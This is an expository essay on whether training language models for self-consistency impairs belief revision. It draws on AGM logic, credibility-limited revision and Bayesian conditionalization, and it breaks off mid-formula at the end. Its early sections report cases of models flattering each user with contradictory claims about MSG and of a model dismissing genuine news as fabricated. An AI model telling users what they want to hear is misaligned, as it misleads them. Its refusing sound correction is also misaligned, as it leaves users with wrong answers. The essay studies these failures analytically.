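# Does Training Language Models for Self-Consistency Impair Their Belief Revision?

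## What self-consistency and belief revision mean for a language model

Language models often give inconsistent answers, such as affirming a claim under one wording and denying it under another. Consistency training tries to reduce this by rewarding answers that are consistent with each other, instead of scoring each answer alone. A model's "belief" here means the answer or probability it gives to a claim. The term doesn't imply inner experience, and it leaves open whether norms of rationality apply to models. Belief revision means changing a belief in response to new information, including information that contradicts it. Consistency training may conflict with belief revision, because a model that has learned to agree with itself might keep a wrong answer even after someone shows it good evidence against that answer.

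Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the lack of consistency with monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer. One user suggests that MSG is safe and just adds flavour, and the model agrees that it is totally safe. When another user suggests that MSG is harmful, the model agrees and warns against eating too much. Each reply pleases the user who gets it, so training that scores replies one at a time gives both a high reward, and the inconsistency is visible only when the two replies are compared.

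A model can also fail in the opposite way, by repeating its answer despite a source that refutes it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed after their training data ended, such as footballers' clubs. The small open model qwen3-8b endorsed the outdated claim in 16 of 49 cases when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page among search results, and in 8 of 49 when that page was put directly into the prompt. Larger models did far better when given the page, with gemma-4-31b going from 14 errors in 50 to none. Correction by argument also has limits. In *Feedback Friction*, a 2025 study of external feedback, a second model with near-complete access to the right answers wrote the corrections. The tested models still levelled off below the accuracy that such help should have allowed.

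A better-known case is harder to judge. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model kept answering that the year was 2024 and dismissed news articles, images and search results as fakes. It accepted the correct date once Karpathy turned on its own search tool. The model was wrong, but without that tool it had no way to check the evidence it was shown. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) measures this difficulty. Four models were shown single passages and asked whether each was fabricated. They labelled 92–100% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 20–68% of the genuine news. How far a model should revise its beliefs therefore depends on what it can verify, and refusing to revise them is not always a failure.

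### Reading a belief from a model

*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's beliefs in three ways and reports that the field has no consensus on which is best. The simplest is to ask the model for a number between 0 and 1. The second is to ask for only T or F and calculate the belief as P(T) / (P(T) + P(F)), using the probabilities the model assigns to its next token (a word or piece of a word). The third is to ask the same question 100 times with random sampling and count how often the answer matches the one the model gives without it.

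These readings can differ for the same answer. Token probabilities depend heavily on the text just before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, holding each answer fixed and varying only that text. The mean token probability was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of answers by probability also changed, so no rescaling would make the two readings match.

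A model's stated confidence is a piece of generated text. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts of where it comes from: a readout of the token probabilities, or a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. If the second account is right, there is no reason to expect stated confidence to match token probabilities, and often it doesn't. On a hard multiple-choice test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 25–60 percentage points above token confidence for the same items. Sampling is a third measure, in which the model restarts its reasoning for each sample, whereas Pal and colleagues' T-or-F question, when it follows a worked answer, measures the model's approval of an answer it has already written.

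How researchers measure a model's confidence can decide the result of an experiment on revision. Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers and checked whether the models defended their more confident answers more often. They used a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match in rank and 0 means no relation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.585 when they measured confidence by sampling and 0.039 when they used token probabilities.

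This problem is smaller for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney-disease screening, games of Werewolf and social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers then fitted a single hidden number per case and tested whether it predicted responses they had held back. It did so well for the most capable models, and one stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance. Both results were much poorer for weak models. A stated probability is therefore a reasonable measure of belief in a frontier model, but a doubtful one in the small open models that researchers can most easily retrain.

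### The training objective

Ordinary training treats answers singly. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a reference answer to a given input, and reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of the answers that the model samples. Pres and colleagues add a function ϕ that scores a whole set of related inputs x₁, …, xₙ together with the outputs y₁, …, yₙ. Let R be a relation between the inputs and S a relation between the outputs. Then

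ϕ = −1 if R holds and S fails,
ϕ = 0 in every other case.

In other words, the model pays a penalty whenever the input relation fails to bring the output relation with it. In the version with a soft constraint, training maximises

L(θ) + λ · E(ϕ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L for the ordinary objective, E(ϕ) for the average of ϕ over sampled outputs, and λ for the importance of consistency. Another version moves the model towards the nearest distribution of answers that satisfies ϕ. In practice this usually means sampling answers, keeping the consistent ones and fine-tuning on them.

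In the MSG case, R holds between two prompts that contain the same question but reveal different user opinions, and S holds between two replies with the same meaning. Answering "safe" to one user and "harmful" to the other scores −1. Giving both users the same answer scores 0, whichever answer it is, so only L can favour the true one. Pres and colleagues also see that a model could satisfy ϕ with replies so cautious that they never contradict anything. They therefore want consistency training to run alongside ordinary training, or with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

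The formula has a further consequence that bears on revision. Suppose the model answers "safe" with probability a to one user and b to the other. The two samples are independent, so

E(ϕ) = −(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)).

A model that ignores the user's opinion has a = b but is still penalized. At a = b = 0.7 the average is −0.42, and it reaches 0 only when both probabilities are 0 or both are 1. A ϕ that compares sampled yes-or-no answers therefore rewards certainty as well as indifference to the user's opinion. The reward for certainty disappears if the model states probabilities and ϕ compares those, because the model would state 0.7 both times.

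ϕ also does not determine which of two conflicting outputs should change. Choosing what to give up is the central problem of belief revision. *Self-CTRL* (2026), for example, uses such a function to compare the rule a model states about its own behaviour with what the model then does. Training may close a gap between the two by changing the behaviour or by relaxing the rule.

### Invariance and equivariance

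An invariance requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in an irrelevant way: f(g(x)) = f(x), where f is the model and g is the change. For example, the answer about MSG should stay the same when only the user's opinion changes. An equivariance requires the output to change in a matching way when the input changes in a relevant way: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the matching change to the output. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that learns in training that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan". Once it answers "true" to that sentence, it should answer "false" to the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period.

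Under their rule, R holds when two statements contradict each other, and S holds when the two verdicts contradict each other. This is slightly too strong, because two incompatible statements can both be false. Both of these are false in real history, so a model that correctly rejected them would score −1. The rule works as intended only when one of the statements is true, or when the trainers want the model to treat one as true.

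Equivariance can require the answer to change when the input changes, whereas invariance requires it to stay the same. The effect of a training method therefore depends heavily on which input changes its designers assign to each category. "I think MSG is harmful" is a cue, meaning text that points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. "A large controlled trial found MSG harmful" would be evidence if the trial were real. Each adds one sentence in favour of the same answer. A model that learns to disregard the cue may or may not learn to disregard the evidence too, and we can't tell which from ϕ unless the training pairs include both.

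### Three things called consistency

A language model is free from contradiction when its answers to different claims are logically compatible. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys the kinds of contradiction that models produce. For example, Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. Another model, Macaw, agreed that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but denied that a magpie has wings.

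Self-consistency can mean indifference to cues, where a model responds the same way to different versions of one question. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) defines consistency training in this sense as encouraging a model to remain stable between a clean version of an input and one with a perturbation, such as a user's opinion, a change of style or a misleading hint.

Agreement with one's own samples or earlier turns concerns the same question answered repeatedly, either in parallel runs or later in one conversation. (The decoding trick known as self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over samples, exploits this kind of agreement but is not itself a form of training.)

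A model can have some of these properties without the others. If it answered "true" to both albatross questions in every run, whatever the user hinted, it would agree with its own samples and ignore cues while contradicting itself. The properties also affect revision differently. To avoid contradiction, a model that accepts a new fact must change other answers to match, but it can also avoid contradiction by rejecting the fact. A model that ignores cues can still revise its beliefs, as long as evidence does not count as a cue. Requiring agreement with earlier turns, taken literally, would make every change of mind an error, including the correct ones.

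### New information in the prompt and in the weights

New information can reach a model through its prompt, which affects one conversation, or through training that changes its weights, which affects all of them. For the prompt, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) separates a context c from a question q and treats the model's answer to q alone as its stored knowledge. A conflict arises when c contradicts that answer. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model's belief, which depends on its weights, from an instance's belief, which also depends on the text in its context window. An instance's belief can change without new evidence. In Smolin and Wilder's test of two models, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case was associated with which sampled passage of reasoning preceded the answer.

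When the evidence is in the prompt, the test is whether the answer follows it. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models keep relying on stored knowledge even in tasks that call for the context alone. The cause of a particular failure may be hard to isolate because pieces of context can also conflict with each other, as can pieces of stored knowledge (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026). Walters and colleagues looked inside models whose prompt contained both a footballer's current page and a line asserting the old club. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club ranked above the old one early in the upper layers but lost its lead in the final ones, so the evidence had an effect but was too weak to change the answer.

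When training changes a model's weights to teach it a new fact, the test of belief revision is whether the model also changes its answers to questions that depend on that fact, as in the Meiji example. Consistency training changes the weights too, so it could affect how much both later prompts and later training change the model's answers.

### The question

The updating rate is the share of a model's wrong answers that it corrects when given evidence. The yielding rate is the share of its correct answers that it drops in response to an unsupported claim or to pressure, meaning disagreement that supplies no new information. The question is whether training that raises a particular kind of consistency lowers the updating rate.

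Counting all changes of mind cannot show whether training impairs belief revision. When Pal and colleagues challenged answers without offering evidence, GPT-4o kept 77% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 61% and 27%. If training made Gemini keep more of its answers, that would look like progress on the correct ones but damage on the wrong ones. The goal is selectivity, which means changing an answer when there is good reason to and keeping it when there is not. The comparison should also use the same questions before and after training. If training corrects the easy errors, the remaining ones are harder, and the updating rate may fall even though the model has become no more rigid.

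Pres and colleagues concede that consistency constraints may hurt performance on tasks where sensitivity to context is useful, and they do not argue for perfect consistency. They call it "an open empirical question" when such training makes a model more robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid.

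## What logic requires of an agent that changes its mind

The standard logical theory of belief revision dates from 1985 and is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It concerns ideal reasoners, not language models. It includes requirements for both consistency and revision, so we can use it to check whether they conflict.

### Belief sets and the black swan

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences, called a belief set, that includes everything that follows from it. No real agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, so Isaac Levi took K to contain what the agent has committed itself to believing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains. On this reading, AGM sets a standard for an agent's beliefs rather than describing them. The Macaw model, for example, had committed itself to believing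 that a magpie has wings even while it denied this.

Three operations change the belief set K. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p with all its consequences and removes nothing, even if the result is contradictory. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

Expansion has only one possible result, but contraction and revision usually have several. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, shows why with an agent that holds four beliefs:

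- a: Every European swan is white.
- b: The trapped bird is a swan.
- c: It comes from Sweden.
- d: Sweden is in Europe.

Together these beliefs imply e, that the bird is white. Then the bird turns out to be black. The agent can restore consistency by giving up any one of the four beliefs. It may decide that some European swans are not white, that it misidentified the bird, that the bird came from elsewhere, or even that Sweden is not in Europe. Consistency alone does not determine which one to give up. If the agent gives up a, it must also decide which of a's weaker consequences to keep. It could go on believing that all European swans except this one are white, or only that all of them except some Swedish ones are.

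Levi broke revision down into the other two operations, in what is now known as the Levi identity:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

The agent with the swan first gives up e, which leaves it with no opinion about the bird's colour, and then adds "the bird is not white". The order matters because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If the agent added the new sentence first, its belief set would contain every sentence in the language, and nothing would distinguish its earlier beliefs from the rest.

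### The six basic postulates

AGM does not prescribe one method of revision. It lists conditions that any acceptable method must meet, and six of them are basic:

- Closure: the revised set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new sentence p is in the revised set.
- Inclusion: the revised set contains nothing beyond what follows from K and p together.
- Vacuity: if p is compatible with K, the agent simply adds p and loses nothing.
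- Consistency: the revised set is consistent unless p contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.

A good reviser must avoid contradiction, which is one of the conditions on this list. Extensionality requires revision to depend on the content of new information, not its wording. This is only part of what researchers want when they train models to ignore irrelevant cues, because a cue like "I think MSG is harmful" adds a sentence to the question instead of rewording it. Agreement with one's own earlier answers is not on the list. The closest condition is Vacuity, which protects old beliefs only when the new information is compatible with them.

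An agent can satisfy the postulates and still respond to every contradiction by forgetting everything except the new sentence and its consequences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Giving up as little as possible is no better. Gärdenfors reports a theorem that an agent following this policy strictly ends up with an opinion on every sentence in the language. After seeing the black bird, it would have a firm view on whether it will rain tomorrow, even if it had none before. Sensible revision lies between these extremes, and the agent needs a ranking of its beliefs to find it.

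### The entrenchment order

Gärdenfors's entrenchment order determines which beliefs the agent gives up last. The order is transitive. If p implies q, then q ranks at least as high as p, because an agent can't give up q while keeping p. A conjunction ranks as high as its lowest-ranked part. Logical truths rank highest, and sentences that the agent does not believe rank lowest.

These conditions are enough to work through the swan case. Because a, b, c and d together imply e, the belief that the bird is white, e ranks at least as high as the weakest of the four. Suppose that nothing else supports e, so that it ranks level with the weakest. To revise, the agent keeps every belief that ranks strictly above e, adds "the bird is not white" and draws the consequences. If the generalisation a is weakest, the agent keeps b, c and d and concludes that some European swan is not white. If the identification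 b is weakest, it keeps a, c and d and concludes that the bird is not a swan. Since a implies that all other European swans are white, that claim ranks at least as high as a and may survive when a does not. If a and b tie for weakest, the agent may drop both and believe only that one of them is wrong.

AGM offers little help on where the entrenchment order should come from. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, identify this as one of the main obstacles to building working systems, along with exact revision being computationally intractable in the worst case. A common suggestion is to rank laws of nature above single facts because they explain more. Jon Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992) collects other criteria: a belief might rank higher because it is more specific, more recent, longer established, more probable or from a better authority. These criteria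 often conflict. Combining them into one order resembles combining voters' rankings, and Arrow's theorem implies that no generally satisfactory method for that exists. Nobody writes down an entrenchment order for a language model, so if a model has something like one, it is a by-product of training.

The beliefs themselves also don't determine the order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, independently, that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets on these matters are identical. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

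Consistency training scores a model's answers. Two models could give the same answers to every question about what is the case, and so earn the same consistency score, but respond differently to new information, as Abe and Bob do. Training could also make a belief harder to dislodge without changing any current answer. A consistency test would not detect this, so researchers have to test revision directly.

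### Revision as a move to the most plausible worlds

Another way to describe AGM revision uses possible worlds, each of which is a complete account of how things might be. Suppose an agent ranks all worlds by plausibility and believes whatever is true in every top-ranked world. When it learns p, it considers only the worlds in which p is true, and comes to believe whatever is true in all the most plausible of them. In the swan example, the worlds it considers include one where the bird is an unusual Swedish swan, one where it is a black goose and one where it escaped from an Australian collection.

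Grove (1988) and Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) proved that a method of revision satisfies the six basic AGM postulates, and two more about compound sentences, if and only if it always moves to the most plausible worlds in some transitive and complete ordering. This statement of the result comes from *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026). An ordering is transitive if, whenever u is at least as plausible as v and v is at least as plausible as w, u is also at least as plausible as w. It is complete if the agent can compare any two worlds.

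Without transitivity, revision can break down. Suppose an agent finds world A more plausible than B, B more plausible than C, and C more plausible than A, and then learns something that rules out all worlds except these three. Each of the three is less plausible than one of the others, so there is no most plausible world to move to.

Booth and Varzinczak study a milder departure, in which each world has a range of plausibility and overlapping ranges count as ties. Such ties are not transitive, because A can overlap B and B can overlap C without A overlapping C. Revision then always has a result, but Vacuity can fail. An agent that believes "if it rained, the street is wet" and learns that the street is dry should conclude that it did not rain. With one of these orderings, it may instead lose the conditional, although nothing has contradicted it.

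A transitive ordering therefore makes revision orderly without making the agent rigid. New information rules out some possible worlds, and the ordering determines which of the remaining ones the agent considers most plausible. Rigidity would have to come from something else, such as a refusal to accept the information. However, the result concerns rankings of plausibility, so a model that learns to rank essays or products transitively does not thereby acquire a good ordering of worlds.

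### Refusing new information

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. It requires the agent to accept any new sentence, however implausible and whatever its source. If each user's opinion counts as the new sentence, the model that told one user MSG is safe and warned another against it satisfied Success. One way to avoid this is to treat the new information as "this user believes that MSG is harmful". A model can accept that without changing its view of MSG, but it then needs a separate rule for when to believe what users believe. AGM has no such rule because it assumes the agent has already decided to trust the information.

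Credibility-limited revision adds the missing decision. The agent has a set C of sentences that it regards as credible, and

K ? p = K ∗ p if p is in C,
K ? p = K if p is not in C.

Other methods set the limit differently. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent has core beliefs that it never gives up, and it rejects any new information that contradicts them. In selective revision, the agent can accept part of a message and ignore the rest.

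An agent that rejects a claim may later accept it. Booth and Varzinczak give the example "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today". A listener may reasonably ignore this at first, then accept it on learning that the King visited a local school that day. Standard versions of credibility-limited revision can't represent this, because they require anything that follows from a credible sentence to be credible too. A listener who would accept the lunch and the school visit together would therefore have to accept the lunch on its own. Booth and Varzinczak drop that requirement. Their version also fits the case of Gemini 3, which accepted the date only once it could search for itself.

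The definition of credibility-limited revision allows C to be arbitrarily small, so the worry about consistency training can be stated formally. An agent whose C contains only sentences compatible with what it already believes can learn new facts but never gives up an old belief. If it starts out consistent, it never contradicts itself, so it would pass every test for contradictions without ever correcting an error. At the other extreme, an agent that finds everything credible agrees with whoever spoke last. Selectivity depends on where C lies between these extremes, which a check for contradictions does not measure.

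### Several changes in a row

The AGM postulates govern a single change and leave open the plausibility ordering that results. Darwiche and Pearl addressed this in 1997 with four postulates for repeated revision. Thielscher and Son (2026) present these four and a later addition in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*. The underlying idea is that learning p should shift the worlds where p is true as a group relative to the other worlds, without changing the order within either group.

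One of the four applies when later information contradicts earlier information. If q implies not-p, then learning p and then q should leave the agent with the same beliefs as learning q alone. Someone who hears that a meeting is on Tuesday, and then accepts that it is on Wednesday, should end up with the beliefs they would have had if nobody had mentioned Tuesday. The later addition, called Independence, requires that an agent who learns p and then q still believe p, unless learning q alone would have led it to reject p.

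Training a model to agree with its earlier turns can violate the rule about contradictory information. If a model answered "Tuesday" and then reads a reliable notice that says "Wednesday", penalizing it for changing its answer gives weight to the earlier answer, which should no longer count. The rule assumes that the agent has accepted the later message, so it gives no reason to follow an unreliable one. Logicians still disagree about exactly how the ordering should shift.

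### Beliefs whose grounds have gone

New information can also remove the support for an old belief without contradicting it, as when someone discovers that a measuring instrument was faulty. The readings may still be right, but the reason to believe them is gone. Gärdenfors (1992), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, gives this as a typical case of contraction. Two schools disagree about whether an agent must always give up a belief that has lost its support.

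According to foundations theories, an agent should hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. The usual example is Doyle's 1979 reason maintenance system, a program that records which beliefs support which. According to coherence theories, an agent may keep a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, even if the agent doesn't remember where it came from. When the agent revises its beliefs, it should change them as little as possible.

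The philosopher Gilbert Harman defended the coherence view in 1986. People rarely remember why they came to believe something, so a strict foundations theory would make most of their beliefs irrational. Harman concluded that a person may keep a belief until there is a special reason to doubt it. Gärdenfors added that keeping track of the sources of every belief takes much effort and is rarely worthwhile, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification.

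The case for foundations is that an agent which keeps whatever still fits can keep beliefs that nothing supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Under Recovery, one of AGM's postulates for contraction, the reader also regains the beliefs about the son and the daughter, although the novel was their only source. Recovery fails if the agent keeps a short list of basic beliefs and derives the rest from it. If the son and the daughter are separate entries on that list, the agent drops both when it stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, and relearning that she had one restores neither.

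Psychologists have observed something similar in debriefing experiments, where participants who learn that the feedback they received was false often continue to believe what it suggested. On Harman's view, such persistence can be rational. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that it is irrational even by the standards of a coherence theory, because these participants have positive information that undermines their evidence, rather than having merely forgotten that evidence.

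Gärdenfors replies to the foundations school that the entrenchment order can carry information about reasons. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. The agent then gives up the belief that it is raining. It also gives up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat if "Oscar wears his hat only when it rains" is more entrenched than "Oscar wears his hat when it does not rain", and keeps that belief if the order is reversed.

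Doyle objects that this fails when a belief has two independent supports. On the best definition available to Gärdenfors, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first also removes the second. When a belief has two supports, giving up either one leaves the belief in place, so neither counts as a reason. Doyle also disputes the argument that keeping track of reasons takes too much work. If the entrenchment order really contained all the information in the reasons, updating it would take about as much work as updating them. Harman's conservatism fits easily into a foundations theory if the agent treats "nobody has challenged this" as a reason that lapses when somebody does. Doyle concludes that the two approaches are much closer than their defenders had thought.

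Doyle's compromise seems right for the question of rigidity. An agent doesn't have to justify every belief continually, but it should respond when it learns that its grounds for a belief are bad. One could test a language model for this by putting an article in the prompt, letting the model answer from it, and then reporting that the journal has retracted the article. The updating rate does not cover this case, because the retraction provides no evidence for a different answer. A model trained to keep its answers consistent could therefore do well on counterevidence and still keep answers that have lost their support.

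### Whether these norms apply to language models

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether a language model ought to be coherent depends on its training. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, so a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A model that has only learned to predict text is judged instead by how well it captures its training data. Those data contain contradictions, so a model that has learned them well may give contradictory answers. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the model's internal states. Norms of coherence then apply as well, because contradictory claims can't all be true.

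Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback rewards what the raters believe to be true, which weakens this argument. They also note that when a current fine-tuned model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it has reasoned badly or has successfully learned contradictory text. In their argument, coherence matters for the sake of truth, so the argument would not support rewarding agreement between answers in a model that has no incentive to get them right.

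They do not think that norms for changing beliefs over time, including the probabilistic rule for updating on evidence, apply to language models yet. It is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. Fine-tuning and direct editing can alter a model's beliefs, but they act on it from outside and give it no reasons. The norms of coherence still apply to the resulting state, however it came about.

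This conclusion is convincing for changes to a model's weights but less so for information in a prompt. Hofweber and colleagues count what people learn from each other in communication as human evidence, and a document in a prompt is at least similar to that. When a model reads a footballer's current page and names the new club, the content of the page explains why the answer changed, much as it would for a human reader. A developer also has reason to want good revision whether or not the model counts as irrational, because a wrong answer that persists after a clear correction misleads the user.

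## What probability theory requires of an agent that changes its mind

AGM treats belief as all or nothing. In probability theory, beliefs come in degrees, so a norm can specify how much new evidence should change a belief. Bayesian epistemology has two central norms for such beliefs. The first is to satisfy the probability axioms, which govern only the beliefs an agent holds at one time, so an agent can satisfy them without ever learning from evidence. The second is conditionalization, which governs how beliefs change when evidence arrives.

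### Coherence at one time

An agent's probabilities are coherent if they obey three axioms. No probability is negative, logical truths have probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that, for any claim H, P(H) and P(not-H) add to 1.

The best-known argument for the axioms uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The argument assumes that an agent with probability 0.75 for a claim will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with probability 0.75 for a claim and 0.30 for its negation. The agent will pay $105 for bets on both, but exactly one of them will return $100, so the agent will lose $5. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that if an agent's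 prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

The agent could refuse to bet. A careless bookmaker might also offer it a sure gain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out. The loss is therefore better seen as a symptom of a fault in how the agent evaluates bets than as the fault itself.

Another argument uses accuracy instead of money. Suppose we score probabilities by their squared distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Then 0.725 for a claim and 0.275 for its negation score slightly better than 0.75 and 0.30, whether the claim is true or false. James Joyce argued in 1998 that for any incoherent set of probabilities, another set is more accurate in every case. This argument suits language models better, because few of them place bets but their developers want them to be accurate.

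### Coherence over time

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.7 to H, the claim that MSG is safe, and a trial is about to report. Let E be the result that the trial finds harm. The agent thinks this has probability 0.2 if MSG is safe and 0.8 if it isn't. (These numbers are invented.) Then

P(E) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38,
P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.368.

Conditionalization requires an agent that learns only E to adopt its old P(H given E) as its new P(H). In effect, the agent discards every possibility in which E is false and scales up the rest, keeping their ratios the same. The agent's probability that MSG is safe falls from 0.7 to about 0.37.

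A second agent starts with the same probabilities and learns E, but keeps its probability for H at 0.7. Its probabilities are coherent before the trial reports, and also afterwards, when it gives 1 to E, 0.7 to H and 0.3 to not-H. The fault appears only when we compare the two times, because the agent earlier gave H a probability of 0.37 on the supposition that the trial would find harm, but still gives H 0.7 after the trial has found harm.

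Being consistent at one time therefore does not guarantee that an agent will revise its beliefs, or prevent it from doing so. Taroni, Garbolino and Bozza (2021) make the same point in *Coherently updating degrees of belief* and quote the statistician Bruno de Finetti on updating. In de Finetti's view, someone who follows Bayes' theorem has not changed their mind, just as someone who says "today is Wednesday" and a day later "it is Thursday" has not. By this standard, the agent that stays at 0.7 has changed its mind, because it has abandoned its earlier view of what the trial result would mean.

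### The diachronic Dutch book

David Lewis devised a Dutch book against agents that plan to update in any other way, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Its bets take place at different times, which makes it diachronic. Against the agent that plans to stay at 0.7, it works as follows:

- Before the report, the agent sells for $36.84 a bet that pays $100 if H is true. If the trial finds no harm, the bet lapses and the agent refunds the price.
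- It also buys, for $12.60, a bet that pays $33.16 if E is true.
- If E turns out to be true, the agent buys for $70 a bet that pays $100 if H is true.

The agent considers each price fair when it makes the bet. If E is false, only the second bet counts, and the agent loses $12.60. If E is true, the two bets on H cancel out. The agent has then taken in $36.84 + $33.16 = $70 and paid out $70 + $12.60, so it again loses $12.60. For each dollar staked on H, the loss is

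|P(H given E) − new P(H)| × P(E),

so it grows with the distance between the agent's new belief and the one its earlier probabilities implied.

This argument is weaker than the one for the axioms. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* (Howson, 1993) credits Ian Hacking with observing that any new set of coherent probabilities is safe from a Dutch book at the moment the agent adopts it. The bookmaker can exploit only a rule that the agent has fixed in advance. The argument therefore counts against a plan to ignore the trial, but not against an unplanned failure to respond to it. This distinction is less sharp for a language model, because the weights fix the probability of each response to a given prompt, and anyone with access can run the prompt beforehand.

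The bookmaker must also know what the agent might learn. Gallow showed that even an agent that conditionalizes can face a sure loss if the possible pieces of evidence overlap, and concluded that diachronic Dutch book arguments are invalid. This problem does not arise in the trial because it either finds harm or does not.

Howson's main objection, which follows David Christensen, is that a person can consistently consider one price fair today and another fair tomorrow, just as they can believe a claim today and its negation tomorrow without contradiction. Howson imagines someone who is certain of a claim but suspects that a brain lesion will make them doubt it tomorrow. They can foresee that they will violate conditionalization, yet their present beliefs are reasonable. Howson concludes that conditionalization describes how an ideal reasoner responds to new information, except when that information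 concerns its own future beliefs.

The objection is convincing against the claim that stubbornness is a kind of contradiction, but the agent still has a good reason to conditionalize. Before the trial, it can use its current probabilities to calculate the expected squared error of each plan. The expected error is 0.21 if it stays at 0.7 whatever happens and 0.143 if it conditionalizes. The agent should therefore expect to be more accurate if it lets the trial change its mind.

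### Doubtful reports and further thought

Conditionalization treats the evidence as certain, but a document in a prompt may be wrong or fabricated. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases:

new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E).

In the example, P(H given not-E) is 0.56 / 0.62 ≈ 0.903. If a user's report raises the agent's probability for E, that the trial found harm, to 0.9, its probability for H falls to 0.42. If the agent thinks the report is worthless, P(E) stays at 0.38 and P(H) stays at 0.7. A test for stubbornness must therefore first establish that the agent accepts the report.

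Beliefs can also change for good reason without new evidence. In 1915, Einstein calculated that general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had no new data. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually read it, would not allow this change. Defenders of conditionalization reply that Einstein did learn that the theory implied the old data. Similarly, a language model that changes its answer after further reasoning may be correcting a mistake.

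### The martingale property

Before the trial reports, the agent knows that its belief will change but not in which direction. Weighting each possible new belief by its probability gives

0.38 × 0.368 + 0.62 × 0.903 = 0.14 + 0.56 = 0.7.

The first product is P(H and E) and the second is P(H and not-E), so they always add up to P(H). The expected future belief therefore equals the present belief, which mathematicians call the martingale property. The agent can think a small rise in its confidence is more likely than a large fall, but it can't expect to become more confident on average, because then it should already be more confident.

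A martingale test can detect an agent that updates only on evidence for the view it already favours. Suppose an agent's belief is 0.7, and it rises to 0.903 if a trial finds no harm but stays at 0.7 if the trial finds harm. If the probability of finding harm is 0.38, the agent's expected future belief is 0.38 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 0.903 = 0.826. This is higher than its current belief, so the agent predictably drifts towards the view it already favoured.

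An agent that stays at 0.7 whatever the trial finds passes the test, because 0.38 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 0.7 = 0.7. So does an agent that updates in the wrong direction, rising to 0.9 when the trial finds harm and falling to about 0.577 when it doesn't. The martingale property constrains only the average change in belief, so passing the test does not prove that an agent is open to evidence. This matters because researchers have used the property both as a training loss and as a test of reasoning models.

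A stricter condition, Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, requires that

P(H given that the agent's later probability for H will be x) = x.

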